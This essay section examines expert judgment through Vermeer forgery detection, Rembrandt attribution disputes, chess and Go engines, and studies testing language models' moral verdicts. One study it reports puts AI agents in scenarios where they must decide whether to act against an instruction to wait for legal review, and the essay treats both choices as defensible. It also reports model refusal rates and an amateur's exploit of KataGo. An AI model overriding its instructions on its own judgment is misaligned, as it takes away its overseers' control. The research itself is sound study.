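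A few defenders of the *Emmaus* held out for years, until a test in the 1960s made their position hard to defend. White lead, the standard white paint of Vermeer's time, contains traces of radioactive lead-210, half of which decays every 22 years, and a little radium, which slowly produces more. Smelting removes most of the radium, so fresh white lead has far more lead-210 than the radium can sustain. The surplus then decays, and after 300 years their decay rates should roughly match. The chemist Bernard Keisch measured 1.5 decays a minute per gram of lead from the lead-210 series and 1.4 from radium in Vermeer's *Lacemaker*, but 8.5 and 0.8 in the *Emmaus*. If the *Emmaus* were 300 years old, its surplus of 7.7 would have halved 13.6 times since the lead was smelted. The surplus would have started about 12,700 times larger, at 98,000 decays a minute per gram, which is implausibly high for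 lead ore.

The resin and the lead rule out Vermeer, but any twentieth-century forger could have used the same materials. Van Meegeren's confession, his demonstration and the dealer's sale identified him as the forger.

### The Rembrandt Research Project

Connoisseurs had meanwhile caused much greater confusion over Rembrandt. *Issues of Attribution in the Rembrandt Workshop*, by the National Gallery of Art curator Arthur Wheelock, traces how the list of accepted paintings grew in the early twentieth century and then shrank. Van de Wetering gives most of the later totals.

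| Year | Author of the list | Paintings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1836 | John Smith | 614 |
| 1921 | Wilhelm Valentiner | 714 |
| 1935 | Abraham Bredius | 624 |
| 1966 | Kurt Bauch | 562 |
| 1968 | Horst Gerson | 420 |
| 1986 | Christian Tümpel | 285 |

*'Unafraid of upsetting the applecart'* (Noce, 2021), an obituary of Van de Wetering, gives the figure of 624, but other scholars count 611 or 630 in the same catalogue. Agreement among experts was not always a sign of honest judgment. Van de Wetering cites research by Catherine Scallen showing that from 1890 Bredius, Valentiner and two colleagues protected one another's attributions, until Bredius began to break away in 1912. Art dealers also published some of the catalogues.

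In 1956 Bob Haak, a young assistant at the Rijksmuseum, saw dozens of Rembrandts leaning against a wall before an exhibition and thought that one man couldn't have painted them all. In 1968 he and the art historian Josua Bruyn founded the Rembrandt Research Project to determine which paintings were Rembrandt's. Schwartz's *On Rembrandtness* describes how its members travelled in changing pairs to study every painting in person and compiled an archive of laboratory data. They put accepted paintings in class A, undecided ones in B and rejected ones in C. The three volumes they published between 1982 and 1989 rejected 116 paintings and seemed likely to leave Rembrandt with about 250.

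The founders had expected to rely mainly on science. After van Meegeren, many scholars suspected that museums were full of modern fakes. But when the team dated the panels and examined the canvases, grounds (the layers under the paint) and painting methods, it found hardly any later imitations. Most of the doubtful pictures could have come from Rembrandt's own workshop, where perhaps a hundred pupils over the years tried to paint as much like him as they could. In terms of the example above, there were no 20 imitations to remove, and the tests could not divide the other 80, so the team went back to judging by eye.

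Van de Wetering, who joined as an assistant and later ran the project, harshly criticized what followed. The members wanted to be scientific, so they wrote out reasons for each verdict, but those reasons assumed that Rembrandt's style had developed in an orderly way. Rembrandt was always experimenting, so they rejected genuine pictures for being untypical. Some members were also what Friedländer called "No" men, critics who reject works partly because rejection looks more rigorous than acceptance. The members believed that unanimity brought them closer to the truth. According to Noce, they met more than a thousand times between 1969 and 1993 to discuss their findings. Their verdicts were therefore far from independent, and their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

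The team split over the Louvre's *Supper at Emmaus*, a 1648 painting unrelated to van Meegeren's. The project rejected it, and Van de Wetering publicly disagreed. In 1993 Bruyn and three other founders resigned, and he carried on without them. He now thought the team had been wrong to lose faith in technical evidence, which could not prove authorship by itself but could narrow the possibilities enough to make the remaining argument manageable.

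A head of a crusader in Copenhagen shows how Van de Wetering worked. Brown called it a mediocre copy of the *Knight with a Falcon* in Gothenburg. Analysts found that it had a quartz ground, a kind known only from canvases by Rembrandt and his workshop, and that its canvas came from the same roll as the *Knight*, which ruled out a later copy. The head is also turned slightly further to one side than the knight's, so the painter had to foreshorten the nose, mouth and forehead differently. Van de Wetering thought no mediocre copyist would have made the task so much harder, which makes a preparatory study much more plausible than a copy. The attribution of the study to Rembrandt rather than a gifted pupil still rests on style and quality.

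### Seventy paintings restored

In 2014 Van de Wetering announced that he was reattributing 70 paintings to Rembrandt. Artnet News reported that the project had earlier rejected 44 of them, and that the total number of accepted Rembrandts now stood at 340 (Schwartz counts 348). If all 44 were among the project's original 116 rejections, he had reversed 38 per cent of the 116. Either the early team or Van de Wetering must have been wrong about each of the 44, and laboratory work had not settled the question either time.

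Many of his colleagues objected. Liedtke, a curator at the Metropolitan Museum in New York, said the scholarly consensus had been against *The Auctioneer*, one of the 70, for thirty years. He also thought an attribution needed a consensus, but Van de Wetering firmly denied this. The table shows that consensus has a poor record with Rembrandt, but a scholar working alone has no colleagues to catch his mistakes.

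Schwartz's more basic objection is that the project never explained why its earlier criticisms had stopped being valid. The 1989 volume had dismissed a self-portrait, now at Buckland Abbey in Devon, for its clumsy structure, weak eyes and untypical X-ray. Apparently relying on such verdicts, Sotheby's told the owner's family that it might fetch about £20,000, and they let it go to the National Trust. After a laboratory examination and cleaning, Van de Wetering accepted it as a Rembrandt, and its estimated value rose to £30 million. The X-ray was judged untypical of Rembrandt in 1989 and compatible with him in 2014, and the reader needs to know which judgment was wrong. Schwartz calls the project "amplified connoisseurship", in which the added science mostly increased the uncertainty.

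Schwartz also asks how much the project contributed to the cuts. The 1956 exhibition that troubled Haak contained 101 paintings, and everyone still accepts 64 of them. Gerson had already dropped or doubted most of the others before the project published anything. By Schwartz's count, the project removed only nine on its own authority.

The question "Rembrandt or not?" may be too crude. Wheelock argues that Rembrandt probably used assistants on his own pictures, especially in the busy 1630s, and that he retouched pupils' work. One painting in Munich has an inscription saying that Rembrandt changed it and painted over it. None of the project's classes covered pictures by two people. For such a picture, the unknown is who painted which part, and critics who answer "Rembrandt" and "pupil" may each be partly right.

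### Training a machine on the catalogues

Wheelock has since helped train a neural network to score paintings from 0 to 1 by how characteristic of Rembrandt they are (Arias–Rosales, Wheelock and colleagues, 2026, *Rembrandt through the eyes of the machine*). According to a Hungarian report on the paper, Múlt-kor's *Mesterséges intelligencia segíthet megkülönböztetni Rembrandt műveit tanítványai festményeitől* (2026), the collection contained 1,325 digitised paintings. Museums attributed 311 of them to Rembrandt, while 158 were by his pupils, 223 by his teachers and contemporaries, and the rest by painters linked or similar to him.

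The network correctly classified 183 of 200 previously unseen paintings, or 91.5 per cent. If the 200 had the same mix as the whole collection, a program that always answered "not Rembrandt" would have scored 77 per cent. When the researchers set aside the cases where the network was least certain, about one in six, its accuracy on the rest rose to 95.8 per cent. That is about seven errors in 167 paintings, so roughly ten of its 17 errors were among the 33 set aside. The network's certainty is therefore a fairly good guide to when it may be wrong.

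The Rembrandt classifier easily rejected works by Raphael, Delacroix and Jan van Eyck, whom few people would confuse with Rembrandt. It had the most trouble with Rembrandt's own pupils, whose work connoisseurs argue about. Colizzi and Soares da Costa (2026) tested several models on paintings whose possible makers worked in very similar styles, and the best model was right about 72 per cent of the time. It reached no firm conclusion about *The Auctioneer*.

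The network also maps the areas that affected its score. For a portrait of a man in a plumed hat, half of the most influential points lay on the face and eyes. When the researchers covered the plume, the score went up, which raises the question of whether a pupil painted it. This is a good use for such a tool because a conservator can then examine the plume.

All the labels came from catalogues. Pace (2026) reports in *Il quadro trovato in una soffitta nel Maine è davvero di Rembrandt?* that the paintings came from public sources and the websites of 102 museums and collections. Those institutions attributed paintings to Rembrandt largely by consulting connoisseurs, and the researchers both trained and tested the network on these attributions. Had they run the same experiment in 1935, they would have trained it on Bredius's 624 Rembrandts and counted it wrong whenever it classified one as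 not by Rembrandt. It would have learned to classify the *Man with the Golden Helmet* in Berlin as a Rembrandt. That painting was then one of the most admired Rembrandts in the world, but scholars now attribute it to someone in his circle. The network's score of 91.5 per cent therefore measures agreement with the labels, as do the scores of models trained on past court rulings.

Wheelock's ratings don't remove the problem. Without seeing the network's scores, he rated 186 of the paintings, including all the ones it had got wrong, and agreed with the catalogues 98.3 per cent of the time. But he was a curator for more than forty years and must have known many of these pictures and their attributions. If the collection included the Rembrandts in Washington, some of the labels were his own. Arias–Rosales and colleagues don't claim that the network is better than human experts.

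One way to avoid relying on the labels is to compare parts of a painting with one another. Van Horn (2026) did this with two works by El Greco, because nobody has securely attributed examples by each of the assistants who may have helped him. Scientific American reports that the program found *Christ on the Cross* to be the work of one painter, as expected. It also found an underlying similarity between parts of *The Baptism* that scholars had attributed to different painters, which might mean that El Greco painted most of it. The sample is very small, though, and finding that one person painted a whole picture doesn't identify that person.

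A high score also means less for a newly discovered picture than for one in a museum. In 2024 a portrait of a girl turned up in an attic in Maine and sold for $1.41 million. The network gave it 84.7 per cent. If that is an accurate probability for a collection like the one in the experiment, with 311 Rembrandts and 1,014 other works, then the picture's appearance raised the odds that it is genuine from about 0.31 to 1 to 5.5 to 1, a factor of 18. If only one in a hundred Rembrandt-like pictures from attics is genuine, the same appearance raises the chance from 1 per cent to about 15. This portrait may well have started with better odds than that, but the network's score doesn't show by how much.

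Companies sell such scores. According to a report carried by KQ2, an American television station, a program from the firm Art Recognition calculated a 91 per cent chance that Rubens did not paint the National Gallery's *Samson and Delilah*. Navigating.art's *What a confidence score can't tell you* discusses Art Recognition's score of 85.7 per cent for a disputed Caravaggio, *The Lute Player*, and warns that the score's meaning is less clear than its precision suggests. The firm also gave a disputed Van Gogh in Oslo a score of 97 per cent, and technical analyses later supported it, which is more useful than a more precise score would be.

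### Scoring the eye on checkable pictures

An assessor can use laboratory tests to find out how far to trust an expert, human or machine, on pictures the tests can't settle. Before the tests, each expert looks at a set of pictures without names, prices or histories and writes down the probability that the supposed maker painted each one. Scientists then test the pictures, and the assessor scores the experts' probabilities wherever tests or documents have confirmed or ruled out that maker.

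A common way to score experts is to square the gap between the stated probability and the truth, then average over all the pictures, so lower is better. An expert who says 90 per cent scores 0.01 if she is right and 0.81 if she is wrong. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 each time. If Bredius was completely certain about the *Emmaus*, he scored 1 on it, and he would need many good verdicts to bring his average back down.

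However, the attribution questions that laboratory tests can settle are not typical. Suppose an expert faces 100 questions about whether a picture is a later imitation and 100 about whether a master or his pupil painted it. She answers 95 per cent of the imitation questions correctly and 60 per cent of the pupil questions. Scientists can settle 80 of the imitation questions but only ten of the pupil questions.

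| | Imitations | Pupils | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on checked pictures | 76 of 80 | 6 of 10 | 82 of 90 (91%) |
| Right on the other pictures | 19 of 20 | 54 of 90 | 73 of 110 (66%) |

Her overall score of 91 per cent would badly mislead a museum that wanted her opinion on the unsettled pictures. The assessor has to score the two kinds of question separately and use far more than ten pictures by pupils. With ten, chance alone can easily move her score on them by 15 percentage points either way, while with a hundred it would usually move it by about five.

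Contracts and old inventories identify the makers of some other pictures, and pupils signed some of their own. Tree rings can rule out a pupil who died before the tree used for a panel was cut down. Assessors could also create their own test cases by having a dozen trained painters work in one studio with the same paints, copying one of them as closely as they can, and then asking experts who painted what. But painters who had imitated a colleague for a month may be easier to tell apart than Rembrandt's pupils were after years in his workshop.

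*Did Vermeer Really Paint "The Love Letter"?* (Nayyar, 2026) reports that the curator Adriaan Waiboer has rejected two accepted Vermeers, *The Love Letter* in Amsterdam and *The Glass of Wine* in Berlin. He finds the paint in the Berlin picture "patchy and pasty" and attributes both works to unidentified pupils, although no surviving document shows that Vermeer had any. Finding seventeenth-century wood, canvas and pigments would not settle the dispute, because they would be consistent with either attribution. To decide how much weight to give his eye here, the museums would need to know how well he judges workshop pictures whose makers are certain. His successes with forgeries would be little help.

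## What chess and Go engines did to expert opinion

Chess and Go players judge positions much as connoisseurs judge pictures, by trained looking, but they find out far sooner how good their judgment is, because a game can end within a few hours. Even so, leading masters' opinions used to settle which positions were good, because a single result is a poor guide. A player can lose from a winning position, and after a 250-move Go game, nobody can be sure which move lost it. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, players adopted a new opening if it did well and dropped it once somebody found an effective reply, which could take years.

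Computer programs called engines now play chess and Go better than any human, and they have overturned some expert opinion about the games. Wine, art and law have no judge so clearly better than their experts.

### Winning games

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Go was harder for computers because it has far more possible positions. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that many experts had thought such a win was still a decade away. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game astonished Lee and the commentators, and professionals began to study the move only because AlphaGo kept winning.

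Winning four games out of five is limited evidence that the program was stronger than Lee, since an equally strong program would do at least that well 19 per cent of the time. But around the end of 2016, an improved version played 60 fast online games against leading professionals and won them all, which an equally strong player would have about one chance in a billion billion of doing. In 2017 it also beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, by three games to none.

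AlphaGo's record shows that it generally judged positions better than professionals did, but not that its 37th move was good, because a win is evidence about the whole game rather than any one move. To test a single move, a player needs an engine that can estimate the chance of winning after that move and after the alternatives. Professionals could do this at home from February 2017, when Leela became the first strong Go program available to the public.

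### Endings that a table solves

In chess endings with few pieces, nobody has to trust an engine, because a computer can work out the right answer for every position. It lists every arrangement of, say, five pieces and marks those in which the player to move is checkmated. It then works backwards, repeatedly marking a position as won if some move leads to one that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. When it can mark no more positions, the rest are draws. Tables built this way now cover every ending with up to seven pieces, including the kings.

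The tables contradicted masters on several endings. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defence for a king and knight against a king and two bishops, and for over a century players believed it secured a draw. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson calculated the whole ending and found that the bishops win from nearly every position. But the win can take 66 moves, and players can normally claim a draw after 50 without a capture or pawn move, so the old advice still had some practical use.

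Thompson had earlier let the grandmaster Walter Browne play a queen against a computer that defended perfectly with a rook. Textbooks treated this ending as a routine win for the queen, but Browne failed to win within 50 moves. He studied the ending, tried again, and won on the 50th move.

An endgame table gives a perfect outside check on the judgments of masters and engines, but only for positions with few pieces left. Like the pictures whose authenticity a laboratory can settle, these positions are not typical. A player's score on solved endings would be weak evidence of how well she judges an opening with all 32 pieces on the board.

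### The corner invasion

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A common way to claim a corner is to place a stone on the fourth line from both edges. The opponent can invade underneath it, on the third line from both edges, and keep a small territory there. Teachers told pupils not to invade this way early in the game, because it gives the other player a wall of stones facing the centre, which the teachers thought was worth more than the corner.

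AlphaGo invaded early in many of its online games and won them, and professionals soon began invading early too. They also copied its refinement of leaving out a pair of exchanges along the edge that players used to make automatically and that strengthened the defender's wall.

Engines also supported some expert opinion. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned only by playing against itself, rediscovered several standard corner patterns that people had worked out over centuries, then later switched to others. This is good evidence for those patterns, because the program could not have copied them from human games.

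Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, counted the patterns formed by the first eight moves in each corner in 52,507 professional Go games from 2003 to 2021. After 2017 the old favourites quickly became rare, and a pattern that had almost never appeared before became the most popular, its share rising to 18.7 per cent. The strongest tenth of professionals took up the new patterns more than the weakest tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest this is because an engine gives a winning probability but no explanation, so a player needs skill to work out why a move is good and how to follow it up.

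### Scoring 5.8 million moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, measured how much professional Go players improved. They analysed 5.8 million moves, all from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. For each one, they had KataGo, an engine much stronger than any human, choose its own move in the same position and estimate the chance of winning after its move and after the professional's. If KataGo's move gave a 54 per cent chance of winning and the professional's gave 51 per cent, the professional's move scored 100 − 3 = 97.

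The quality of professional Go players' moves hardly changed for 66 years, then began to rise after AlphaGo's victories. Moves improved by an average of about 0.6 percentage points of winning probability, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Over the 30 moves each player makes in the first 60, that would add up to about 18 percentage points.

Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Shin and colleagues called a move novel if it was the first in its game to produce a sequence not in the earlier records. Novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than others before AlphaGo, and only 0.09 points lower afterwards. On these figures, novel moves had nearly caught up with familiar ones but not passed them, although Scientific American's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* describes them as contributing more than familiar moves after AlphaGo.

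Shin and colleagues tested whether professionals had simply memorised the engines' moves. When they removed the 40 per cent of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still showed improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99 per cent of games have left all known sequences by move 21. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choice improved too.

These tests don't address the problem that an engine supplied the measure of quality. Professionals who train with engines pick up their habits, so part of the rise may only mean that people now play more like KataGo. The network that scored Rembrandts was open to the same objection, because its labels came from catalogues. KataGo's estimates are more trustworthy than those labels, because an engine that judged positions badly would lose games. But if KataGo misjudges some kind of position and professionals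 have copied the mistake, Shin and colleagues would have counted it as an improvement. Players' official ratings can't show whether play improved overall, because they depend on games between people and would not change if everyone improved equally.

### A head start of two stones

Playing against an engine tests human judgment without relying on the engine's evaluation of it. People can no longer compete with the best engines on even terms, so they take a handicap (Go Magic, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, 2026). In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo with a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). He had five hours per game and KataGo had 20 seconds per move. He lost the first game, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5 (권, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, 2026).

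Three games are too few to establish the size of the gap, but a longer series against the same version of KataGo, repeated every few years, would show whether people were getting stronger.

A very strong record does not guarantee good judgment in every case. In February 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo by steering it into odd positions that it misjudged, the journalist Choi reported in *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*. *Champion Model Is No Go* describes a program that beat KataGo with moves that a middling human could have countered.

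### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero's puzzles

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find chess knowledge in an engine that people lack, and to teach it to them. They used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its choices differ from human habits from the first move. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* measures the variety of first moves in bits. Games recorded between 1400 and 1800 had 0.33 bits, equivalent to an even choice among 1.3 moves, because nearly everyone began with the king's pawn. By the end of the twentieth century, top players had reached 1.87 bits, or 3.7 moves. AlphaZero began by playing all 20 legal first moves, and as it trained the variety fell to 2.86 bits, or about 7 moves.

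Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's neural network for concepts, which they defined as patterns of internal activity that distinguished the plans it chose from those it rejected. They kept a concept only if training another program on examples of it helped that program find AlphaZero's moves. The network's activity on positions from AlphaZero's own games also had to account for the concept better than its activity on positions from human games. They then turned examples of each remaining concept into chess puzzles.

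Four leading grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues report the scores as percentages without naming the players. These counts follow from the percentages and the numbers of puzzles.

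| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four grandmasters improved, and together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. If both sets of puzzles were equally hard, chance would produce a difference that large about 4 per cent of the time. If the first grandmaster is left out, chance would produce the remaining difference about a quarter of the time. Schut and colleagues don't describe a control group that solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's calculations, so the second set may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have got used to the kind of answer wanted. An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. The grandmasters often mentioned that move in their comments on the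 new puzzles but chose another.

The grandmasters' comments are better evidence that they learned something. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero's plan was to attack with the bishop first, provoke Black into pushing a pawn at it, and only then retreat to that square. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king, which in one line of play makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" and explained how the pawn's new position would help White attack. A grandmaster who can follow the moves to the end can judge the plan without relying on AlphaZero's record.

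AlphaZero gives less weight than human players do to keeping pieces and protecting the king, and more to space and active pieces. It also often advances the pawns at the edges of the board. Schut and colleagues think some of these differences come from the opponents each side plays. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so its moves suit an opponent who replies as well as possible. A grandmaster may choose a slightly worse move in a winning position because it leaves less room for error, or complicate a drawn position in the hope that the opponent makes a mistake. These choices may be better against a human.

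### Training with engines

According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, a summary of a 2026 magazine report, professional Go players now train with KataGo every day, and Shin Jin-seo plays the engine's choice more than 37 per cent of the time. This does not necessarily mean he is copying it, since in Shin and colleagues' data professionals' opening moves since 1950 matched KataGo's about 40 per cent of the time.

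Openings have become much more alike, however. Choi and colleagues found that the four most popular corner patterns made up 8 to 13 per cent of the total before 2017 and as much as 37 per cent afterwards. By another measure, variety fell from the equivalent of about 200 equally popular patterns to about 20. Agreement among professionals is now weaker evidence than it was, because many of them have learned their openings from KataGo, like tasters with the same teacher.

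Players also enter more complicated positions than they used to. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) used KataGo's estimates to measure how strongly the fights in different parts of the board depend on one another, and checked the method with a second engine. In professional games, this dependence was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its earlier level. They link the start of the rise to early programs such as Crazy Stone. That is doubtful, because those programs still needed large handicaps to beat professionals, but the peak after AlphaGo fits their account. People still make more mistakes as the number of fights grows.

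In chess, 60 per cent of the experts surveyed for *Mixture of Masters* (2026) thought that heavy reliance on AI had made players' styles more alike. All of them thought that surprise still mattered in games between people. An engine's evaluation can be correct and still be bad advice, according to *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025), because the engine may rate a position as winning on the strength of one precise sequence of moves that a human player would never find. A reader commenting on *how go players disempower themselves to ai* pointed out that an engine is also a poor companion for reviewing a game, because it can't discuss it.

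### Why players accepted the engines

Players could recognise a better judge because they agree on who has won, an engine can play as many games as anyone wants, and each game takes only hours. If professionals had been able to play AlphaGo only once a year, its 60 online wins would have taken 60 years, and most of the doubters would have died before seeing enough games to be convinced. There would have been no record of wins to convince them at all if players could not agree on who had won, just as people often cannot agree on which answer to a moral question is right.

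Engines have settled much less about the parts of Go that have no agreed result, such as beauty. In an interview quoted on a chess forum (towforce, 2026, *Article*), Lee Sedol, who retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, said that he had learned Go as an art, and that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art". Another professional might reply that a game full of ideas no human had thought of is more beautiful than the old ones, and playing each other at Go would not settle their disagreement.

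## What tests of AI moral judgment have found

AlphaGo proved its skill at Go by winning games, but moral questions have no final score that could prove an AI system's judgment. Researchers have instead asked models the same question repeatedly, compared their verdicts with people's, had people judge advice without knowing who wrote it, and graded the reasons models give. The results mean little unless we know how people do on similar tests, especially professional ethicists.

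### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

In a case called Switch, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In a case called Push, she can stop it by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. Many philosophers think pushing is worse. Some justify this by the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using a person's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect. A philosopher's view of the two cases shouldn't depend on which one she reads first.

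Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which people saw the cases affected their judgments, and by about as much for professional philosophers as for other people. In a larger follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 people with graduate degrees in other fields. Participants rated each case on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. When Switch came first, 24 per cent gave Push and Switch the same rating, but when Push came first, 45 per cent did. The shift was not significantly smaller for philosophers. Among the 99 professors who specialised in ethics, some of whom saw a trapdoor instead of a push, the share giving equal ratings was 26 per cent when Switch came first and 56 per cent when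 it came second.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. Order also affected philosophers who said they already held a stable opinion.

Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a safe programme and a risky one for dealing with a disaster. When the options described how many people would die, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the risky programme, compared with 32 per cent when the same options described how many would be saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83 and 43 per cent.

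Someone might reasonably change her mind about the second case after learning from the first, but this is a poor explanation for the philosophers' answers, because 77 per cent of them already knew such cases. One of the 2012 results, however, did not replicate. In 2012, 62 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect if they had seen Switch first, and 46 per cent if they had seen Push first. In 2015 the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain.

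In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and lay people. Framing affected the philosophers somewhat less, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they found none of the stark gaps between experts and others that one would expect in chess or mathematics. So if an AI model's verdicts shift with the wording of a case, that alone does not show that it judges worse than a specialist in ethics.

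### Asking a model again

*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports how two OpenAI models answered two questions 1,000 times each. One question was whether to pull a lever to divert a trolley, and the other was whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop it. The last column of the table, calculated from the other four, gives the chance that two answers from the same model would match.

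| Model and question | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refused | Two answers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, lever | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% | 33% |
| GPT-4o, footbridge | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% | 80% |
| o1-mini, lever | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 98% |
| o1-mini, footbridge | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% | 31% |

Each model was fairly consistent on one question but not the other, like the tasters who were reliable with Sauvignon Blanc but not with Pinotage. Both models date from 2024, and the cases divide people too.

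van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used more ordinary quarrels. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, had to say whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault, or that they couldn't tell. When the researchers simply asked again, the models disagreed with themselves in 4 to 13 per cent of cases. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts, which is no more than asking again would do.

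Changing who told the story mattered much more. When another model rewrote the posts in the third person, or as a first-person account without the forum's jargon, 24.3 per cent of verdicts changed. Some of these changes may be sensible, because readers have reason to trust a neutral narrator more than a party to the quarrel. But the researchers had kept the underlying conflict the same, and two people who checked 100 of the edited posts agreed that it was. The models also blamed narrators more when a post said that most people thought the narrator had overreacted, and a sentence insisting that the narrator had done nothing wrong often backfired.

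The format of the question had the largest effect. On a sample of 1,200 posts, the two formats that required one of the fixed verdicts produced the same verdict only 67.6 per cent of the time. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a format with no instructions, all three matched for only 35.7 per cent of the combinations of model and post. These figures probably exaggerate the inconsistency. Verdicts were most likely to change on posts where nobody was at fault, and the sample contained as many of these as posts where the narrator was at fault. Another model also had to sort the free-form answers into categories, a task on which two people agreed only 66 per cent of the time.

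Unlike the CWS index, these rates don't measure whether a model judges different cases differently, so a model that blamed every narrator would look perfectly stable.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine leading models as agents that had to act, not just give an opinion. In one scenario, the model monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. It has been told to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will be harmful. They wrote each scenario in five wordings with the same facts and at five levels of severity, from a contained leak to one that poisons a nature reserve and a school, and ran each combination 100 times. They treated both acting and waiting as defensible, but set four conditions. A model's choices should not depend on the wording, switch back and forth as the stakes rose, or be split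 almost evenly between acting and waiting. The fourth condition used extra versions of each scenario in which everyone affected preferred the same option and the relevant authorities permitted it. In those, the model should not choose the other option.

No model met these conditions in all three scenarios. Rewording alone changed how often one model acted by 99 percentage points. That was the largest change in 135 comparisons (nine models, three scenarios and five levels), so it doesn't show what is typical. Doing well in one scenario didn't predict doing well in another.

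### Whether a model's choices fit one ranking

A model can answer each question the same way every time and still contradict itself across questions. If it judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no ranking of the three fits its choices. Choices without such circles are called transitive. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), Wasson, Song and colleagues tested whether the choices of GPT-5.2, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama 4 were transitive. They showed each model pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was worse. The descriptions covered seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, emotional harm, disloyalty and degradation. With six levels of severity and two orders of presentation, each model produced 12 sets of choices, for a total of 60.

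In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the items matched the model's likelier choice in every pair. Only eight sets met a stricter test, in which the model had to follow the ranking at least 90 per cent of the time. Wasson and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that the models weigh moral values. But 36 consistent sets is far more than chance would produce. Seven items make 21 pairs, and if a coin decided each pair, a consistent ranking would appear in about one set in 416 (2²¹ ÷ 7!).

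The rankings were less stable. When the researchers swapped which description came first, the ranking changed or broke down in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm fell from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, but it kept the same result in only three of six comparisons.

Averaging can hide these effects. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over severity and order, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, always with physical harm as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad, as most people had ranked them in an earlier experiment. But suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of calling physical harm worse than disloyalty when harm comes first and a 40 per cent chance when it comes second. The average of 65 per cent looks like a mild preference, although the model's more likely answer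 changes with the order. Averaging is a standard way to cancel a habit of favouring the first option, so the shared ranking may reflect a real tendency. However, someone who asks a model for advice presents the options in only one order, which may affect the answer.

The test also measured choices before the models had done any reasoning, and a model that thinks first may choose differently.

### Matching people's verdicts

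*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one asked the models for verdicts, and 52 (75 per cent) compared the answers with a reference standard, such as the verdicts of crowd workers or experts. Only 28 tested consistency, and ten tested whether verdicts fell within an acceptable range. Some papers did more than one of these. Snoswell and colleagues object to using a reference standard in most complex cases, because reasonable people disagree about them and there is no ground truth to match. They make an exception for extreme cases, where a model that gives the wrong answer has clearly failed.

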